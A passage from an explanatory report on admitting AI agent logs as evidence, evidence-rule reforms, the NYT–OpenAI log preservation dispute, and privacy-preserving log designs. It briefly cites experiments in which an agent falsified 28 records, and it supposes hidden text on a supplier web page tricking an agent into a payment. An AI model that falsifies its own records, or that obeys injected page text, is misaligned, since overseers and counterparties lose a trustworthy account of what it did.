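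Changes to the criminal rules would not help the supplier, but Arbuthnot also asked the minister to look at civil cases. If an English court presumed in 2030 that the manufacturing firm's harness had been working, the supplier would have to find a fault in software it had never seen. Its obvious first step would be to request the harness's version history and error reports.

Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* describes a bug in the English courts service's own software that caused evidence to be lost or overwritten, or to appear lost.

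### Getting an agent log into evidence

Before an American court considers a record, the party offering it has to show that it is authentic, meaning it is what they claim. Since December 2017, two federal rules have let a party do this with a written certificate instead of a live witness. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process that produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, if a qualified person certifies that the copy is identical, usually by comparing hashes. The other side gets notice and can object.

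If a firm copies its agent log to a disk for trial, Rule 902(14) lets an expert certify that the copy matches the original by comparing their hashes. The certificate doesn't show that the original was accurate, so copies of all 28 records that aider falsified in the experiments by Dai and colleagues could have been certified.

Rule 902(13) is similarly limited. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) repeats an earlier official note that the other side can still argue that a computer's output is unreliable after it has been certified. The committee, which drafts the federal evidence rules, has looked for a way to test that reliability when AI is involved.

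Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply the standards for expert witnesses to AI output that resembles an expert's opinion but is offered without an expert. An example is a facial recognition match presented by an officer who only ran the software. After public comment, the advisory committee rewrote the rule so that the party using the output would ordinarily have to provide an expert. Under the draft note, judges should ask what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output.

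A plain entry recording a payment would probably fall outside Rule 707 because it isn't an opinion, but the agent's later explanation of the payment might fall within it. If a manager testified, "I asked the agent, and it said the employee had approved the supplier", the court would be hearing an AI system's conclusion from someone who couldn't explain how the system had reached it. Bellin argues that no current rule squarely blocks such testimony, according to an abstract reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026).

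The committee decided in May 2026 not to advance Rule 707 for now. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee planned an October symposium on whether the rule is needed, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

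One reason for waiting is a lack of cases. In a hearing packet from U.S. Courts (2026), one witness reported searching the case law up to January 2026 and finding no attempt to use generative AI's conclusions without an expert. Others told the committee that the problem was already occurring, especially in criminal cases. Both could be right, since many evidence rulings never appear in a published opinion.

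The committee is also holding a draft Rule 901(c) in reserve for deepfakes, which could matter more for logs. A party alleging that generative AI fabricated an item would first need enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. The other side would then have to prove that the item was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than usual. A firm that had anchored its log in 2026 could meet that standard fairly easily. But an opponent who suspected that the firm had generated a whole log in 2030 might never get past the first step, because any evidence of fabrication would be on the firm's computers.

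English civil courts admit most documents and leave the parties to argue about their weight. Under the Civil Evidence Act 1995, an officer of a business can certify that a document is part of its records, and the court can then receive it without further proof. The manufacturing firm would therefore have little trouble getting its agent log admitted, and the supplier would have to persuade the judge not to rely on it.

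### Disclosure under the EU's product liability directive

The European Union's directive on defective products deals with the claimant's lack of access more directly, through the disclosure orders and presumption of defect described earlier. No court has applied them yet, because they cover only products marketed from 9 December 2026.

Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court can also require a party to present its evidence in an accessible and understandable form, which would help a family that received several gigabytes of agent logs. A defendant can also ask for disclosure. If a user deleted the chat with a home assistant, its maker could ask for any copies the user still had.

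Under these rules, a court could presume a defect if a maker behaved as Tesla did in *Benavides*. Tesla mistakenly said it did not have the snapshot data, which was on its servers and therefore at its disposal.

The directive helps a claimant less if the maker deleted the logs after the minimum period the law requires. The claimant would then probably have to fall back on the presumption for cases that are excessively difficult to prove. But a maker can't avoid the disclosure rule by building a high-risk system that records nothing. Courts must also presume a defect when a product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, and under the directive's preamble this includes products that lack the means to log their operation as the law requires.

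### Cases that never reach a court

The closest decision to a dispute over an AI agent is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which concerned the airline's chatbot. A customer asked it about reduced fares after a death in the family. It told him he could apply for the discount after travelling, which contradicted the airline's policy. He had saved a screenshot, and a tribunal in British Columbia awarded him about C$650 in damages. Without the screenshot, he would have had to ask the tribunal to take his word for what the chatbot had said more than a year earlier.

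Other litigation about AI records has addressed questions other than what an agent did. The order to preserve ChatGPT logs, for instance, came from a copyright case.

Published cases are a biased sample of disputes because people usually sue when they have some evidence, such as a screenshot or an expert's examination of a chip. Suppose companies delete the main record in 100 disputes where the customer is in the right. Another copy survives in 10 of them, and 8 of those customers sue, but only 2 of the other 90 do. The court reports will then contain 10 cases, and the evidence will have survived in 8 of them, even though it survived in only 10 of the 100 disputes.

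Reported cases can also be biased in the opposite direction, making record-keeping look worse than it usually is. Companies settle many cases in which their own records would embarrass them, and those records never become public. Disputes that a complete log resolves in a day don't reach a court either.

The Horizon cases show that a lack of successful challenges doesn't mean records are reliable. For most of the years it was prosecuting people, the Post Office could point to a long list of convictions and guilty pleas. But many subpostmasters had pleaded guilty to false accounting because they could not explain the shortfalls and hoped to avoid prison.

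## Keeping records against deleting personal data

Lawsuits over missing evidence show the harm that deletion can do, but keeping records harms far more people, most of whom never have a dispute.

### The case for deletion

In a single week, a household agent might write to a clinic about a test result, check a bank balance before paying the rent, and answer a friend's email about a divorce. A full log contains all of this, including the exchange with the friend, who never chose to use an agent and probably doesn't know the log exists. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) lists passwords, payment information and agents that act for people among the things users entrust to the company, and describes such data as some of the most sensitive in their digital lives.

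Suppose one agent run in 10,000 leads to a dispute more than a year later. An operator that keeps every log for that one dispute also holds 9,999 logs that nobody will need, and a thief who breaks in can take all of them. Encryption helps against thieves, but it doesn't stop a court from ordering the operator to hand over the logs, or the operator's own staff from misusing them. An employer that kept logs to defend itself against claims could later use them to rank its employees or train a model. People who expect a permanent record may avoid asking an agent about an embarrassing symptom.

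Deletion protects people from all of these risks, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Ryan Kriger, a university lecturer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, argues that a company that cared about privacy wouldn't collect so much data. Some customers ask for zero data retention for this reason.

But deletion can also hurt the person it is meant to protect. The employee in the supplier dispute needs the sentence in which they asked only for a part, and that sentence is personal data.

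### What the GDPR requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable living people. The UK has a very similar law, which would apply to the manufacturing firm. The price one company paid another for a part isn't normally personal data, but the employee's instruction and the names in the supplier's emails are.

Three of the GDPR's rules favor deletion. Under data minimization, a firm may hold only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Under storage limitation, it may keep the data in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. The right to erasure lets people demand deletion in certain circumstances, such as when the firm no longer needs the data.

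The right to erasure has exceptions. A firm can refuse if it needs the data to bring or defend a legal claim, or if another law requires it to keep the data. If the employee left in 2028 and asked the firm to erase the instruction, the firm could probably refuse because the contract claim stays open until 2032. It would still have to justify how long it kept the instruction, because this exception doesn't override storage limitation.

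People can also ask a firm to restrict their data instead of erasing it, for example when the firm no longer needs the data but the person needs it for a legal claim. The firm must then store the data, but without the person's consent, the firm can use it for little besides legal claims. This suits a disputed agent log well, because the log survives but the firm can't use it to train a model. However, the person would have to know about the dispute before the firm deleted the log.

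### Whether a possible lawsuit is a good enough reason

Regulators let firms keep some personal data for possible legal disputes, but not everything. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office tells organizations not to keep personal data indefinitely "just in case". It accepts that a firm may need some information to defend itself against future claims, but expects the firm to delete anything that couldn't be relevant, and to delete the rest once a claim can no longer arise. The French regulator, the CNIL, lets firms move records they may need for a dispute into an archive with restricted access, after separating them from the rest.

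Under this approach, the firm could justify keeping the payee, the grant and the instruction for six years, but it would find it much harder to justify keeping every email the agent happened to read for that long.

Agents make the sorting harder, because in March 2026 nobody could have known that a particular web page would matter. That is a fair reason to keep the full log for a while, but not until every possible claim has expired.

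### The fight over ChatGPT logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had copied its articles to train models and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduced them. The Times and the other news organizations that joined it wanted to check OpenAI's output logs (stored copies of conversations).

In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve all its chat logs. She asked whether it could instead separate or anonymize the chats that users had asked it to delete. By May, OpenAI still had not said whether it would do so without an order. In her *Order* (Wang, 2025) of 13 May, she told it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

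In its objection to the district judge, OpenAI (2025) called the order sweeping and unprecedented and said it threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explained that the order covered ordinary consumer accounts, the Team plan and most API customers, but not customers on the Enterprise or Edu plans or those with zero data retention. OpenAI put the data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access.

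The two sides then negotiated an end to the order. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's duty to save new data as of 26 September 2025, but required it to keep the data it had already saved. According to Maatman, Donoho and Ryan's *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025), the deal excluded data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and added targeted preservation for a list of accounts. OpenAI said in October that it still held some data from April to September. The data probably starts in April because of OpenAI's 30-day deletion process, since a chat deleted in late April would still have been on its servers when the order arrived.

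By then the argument had moved to which chats the plaintiffs could read. They had asked for a sample of 120 million from December 2022 to November 2024, and OpenAI had proposed 20 million. OpenAI says an earlier demand was for 1.4 billion. OpenAI removed identifying details from the 20 million but then objected to handing over all the chats. It offered instead to search the sample and produce only the relevant ones.

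Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026 (National Law Review, 2026). Stein thought the small size of the sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order limiting access protected users well enough. He rejected a comparison with wiretaps because users had sent their chats to OpenAI voluntarily.

Removing the details also caused a dispute. The version OpenAI produced in December 2025 contained over 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool. That is an average of more than 1,200 for each of the 15.4 million logs Wang mentioned at a hearing. She called the data unusable, and OpenAI supplied a less redacted version on 22 January. In March she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter to block the reproduction of protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York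 Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

The news organizations asked for sanctions in July, as ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) reported. In their motion, the News Plaintiffs (2026) alleged that OpenAI had deleted billions of chats after the lawsuit began and kept deleting them after the May 2025 order. They said OpenAI had replaced over a million chats in the sample because the originals were gone and another 731,402 because of a processing error, about 9% of the sample in total. They also said OpenAI already had 78 million de-identified chats when it told the court that searching its logs would require a costly new system. They asked the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to find that the logs would have shown substantial copying.

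These are one side's allegations. In August OpenAI accused the plaintiffs of trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that it complied with the order to produce the 20 million chats, and that the Times itself had deleted evidence of its own use of OpenAI's models. In early November the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether either side could win without a trial, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

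The plaintiffs gained a large body of evidence, but it may be skewed, because people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall may be more likely than others to have deleted their chats. OpenAI got a smaller sample and an end to its open-ended duty to keep chats, but it had to hand over chats it wanted to withhold and now faces accusations about the ones it deleted.

The preservation order did not benefit OpenAI's users. For about four and a half months, many of them could not count on the company to erase chats they had deleted, and the plaintiffs' lawyers and consultants could read de-identified chats from people with no connection to the case. The order was so broad partly because nobody had agreed earlier on a narrower way to preserve the evidence.

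### Separating the proof from the contents

A log can let people delete or withhold some of its contents without breaking the proof that the rest is unchanged. The permanent log of the Agent Flight Recorder, the prototype by Bindschaedler and colleagues, holds only hashes and basic details such as the tool's name and the time. The recorder can encrypt the full contents of each event and store them elsewhere.

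Each event has its own encryption key, which the system derives in two steps:

batch key = HKDF(master secret, batch number)

event key = HKDF(batch key, event number)

HKDF is a standard function that always gives the same output for the same input but can't feasibly be reversed. If an auditor is investigating three events out of 1,000, the firm hands over the keys for those three. The auditor can then decrypt those events and check each against its hash in the log, but can't work out the other 997 keys.

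This protection fails if a court orders the firm to hand over a batch key, because the other side can then derive the key to every event in that batch. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that later versions could use zero-knowledge proofs, which would show that an event followed a policy without revealing the event's contents. Until then, the firm's lawyers should ask the court to limit its order to event keys.

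The same derivation makes deletion harder. Destroying an event key achieves nothing while the batch key exists, because anyone with the batch key can derive the event key again. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore say that the firm has to destroy or replace the batch key. To delete one event from a batch of 100, the firm would first have to re-encrypt the other 99. By their formula, the master secret can also regenerate the batch key, so the firm would have to replace the master secret and any backups too.

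A simpler option is to give each event an independent random key. Destroying one key would then erase one event, and a court order for one key would reveal only one event. For an operator with a million events a day, six years of 32-byte keys would take up about 70 gigabytes.

The firm can also redact part of an event if the software hashes each field separately when it writes the log. Suppose the record of the supplier payment has fields for the payee, the amount, the approver and a note that mentions the employee's medical appointment. The software computes the event's hash from the four field hashes. The firm can then show a tribunal the first three fields and only the hash of the note, and an expert can still recompute the event's hash. A match proves that the visible fields are original, but it doesn't prove that the note is irrelevant.

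Somebody therefore has to decide what is relevant, and the other side may not trust the firm to do it. The news organizations objected to OpenAI's offer to search the sample itself for the same reason. With the Flight Recorder, an auditor can at least see when each event took place and which tool it used, and ask about any that look suspicious. But those details can also reveal personal information, for example if the tool is called "book clinic appointment".

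An independent custodian could hold the encrypted contents. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares this with aviation, where the manufacturer seals the flight recorder and an independent investigator opens it, so nobody has to rely on the crew's account. For agents, the paper proposes using secure hardware to confirm which software wrote the log.

Splitting the key would keep the custodian from reading the log alone. In a two-of-three scheme, the firm, the custodian and an arbitration body each hold one part, and any two parts open the log, so the firm can't destroy it alone. However, at least two of them have to destroy their parts when the retention period ends, and outsiders have no sure way to confirm that they have.

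### Whether a hash is personal data

A hash of personal data can still be personal data. European regulators said in 2014 that hashing generally disguises a person's identity without making the data anonymous, because someone can often guess the input. A UK mobile number has nine digits after the initial 07, which gives a billion possibilities. A computer that hashes 100 million numbers a second could try them all in 10 seconds.

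The usual fix is to add a long random value to the data before hashing it. Without that value, nobody can check a guess at the data against the hash. Once the firm deletes both the data and the random value, the remaining hash is probably no longer personal data in any practical sense, though a regulator might disagree if other details in the log still pointed to someone. The Flight Recorder paper doesn't describe adding a random value to its hashes, so even after the keys are gone, someone could guess a short, predictable event and check the guess against its hash.

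The answer may also depend on who holds the hash. The EU's Court of Justice held in September 2025 that coded data can be personal for an organization that can link it to someone but not for a recipient that can't. A hash in the firm's log would therefore be personal data while the firm still had the original, but a Merkle root on a public blockchain probably wouldn't be personal data for a stranger who saw only the root. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining details can be linked to a person.

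### A schedule for the supplier payment

The firm could divide the record of its payment on 31 March 2026 into three tiers and delete the most revealing material first.

| Tier | What it contains | Keep until | Reason | Later challenge that becomes undecidable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full content | Prompts, web pages, model replies and tool results | 31 December 2027 | Time for the annual accounts to expose a problem | "The supplier's web page tricked the agent" |
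| Core fields | Instruction, grant, approver, payee, amount and policy, plus a list of all grants | 31 July 2032 | Time for a contract claim to reach the firm | "Nobody approved this payment" |
| Hashes | A hash of each record, with its time-stamps and proofs | 31 July 2041 | Outer limit for most negligence claims about hidden damage | "This copy of the order is genuine" |

The first period is 21 months, because a payment can be made up to 12 months before the financial year ends, and a private company in the UK then normally has nine months to file its accounts.

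The second adds four months to the six years for a contract claim, because a claimant in England normally has four months after starting a claim to serve it within the country. Tax rules may require the firm to keep the invoice itself for a few months longer.

The hashes are most useful if somebody else kept a copy. For example, the firm might sue the contractor that set up the agent for negligence in 2038. English law generally allows up to 15 years for such claims if nobody could have noticed the damage sooner. If the contractor still had the agent's original settings, the hash could show whether they were genuine. Fraud can extend these deadlines further, and no schedule can fully cover that risk unless it keeps everything forever.

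A legal hold should suspend the schedule as soon as any of these happens:

- someone disputes the payment in writing or threatens to sue
- an auditor, insurer, bank or regulator asks about it
- the firm finds that the payment broke its own policy
- the employee asks the firm to restrict the data instead of deleting it.

The hold should cover everything linked to that payment and the complete list of grants for the period, but not every log the firm has. The firm should also ask the model provider for its copy the same day, since that copy may be deleted within days. When the dispute ends, the normal deletion schedule resumes.

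Under this schedule, a tribunal in 2030 would have the employee's instruction, any grant and the purchasing policy, so it could probably decide whether anyone had authorized the payment. It probably couldn't decide whether hidden text on the supplier's page had influenced the agent. If a web archive had saved the page, the firm's hash could confirm that the agent had read that version, but a single changed advertisement would make the hashes differ.

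Data minimization can also damage evidence by removing records that have nothing to do with the dispute. The directors' case depends on the complete list of grants. If the firm erased some unrelated grants in 2029 at the request of the people who had approved them, no one could settle the question, just as if a server had lost them. The firm could avoid this by removing only the approver's name and keeping the payee, the amount and a note of the deletion, much as the US stock market's audit trail dropped customers' names but kept their trades.
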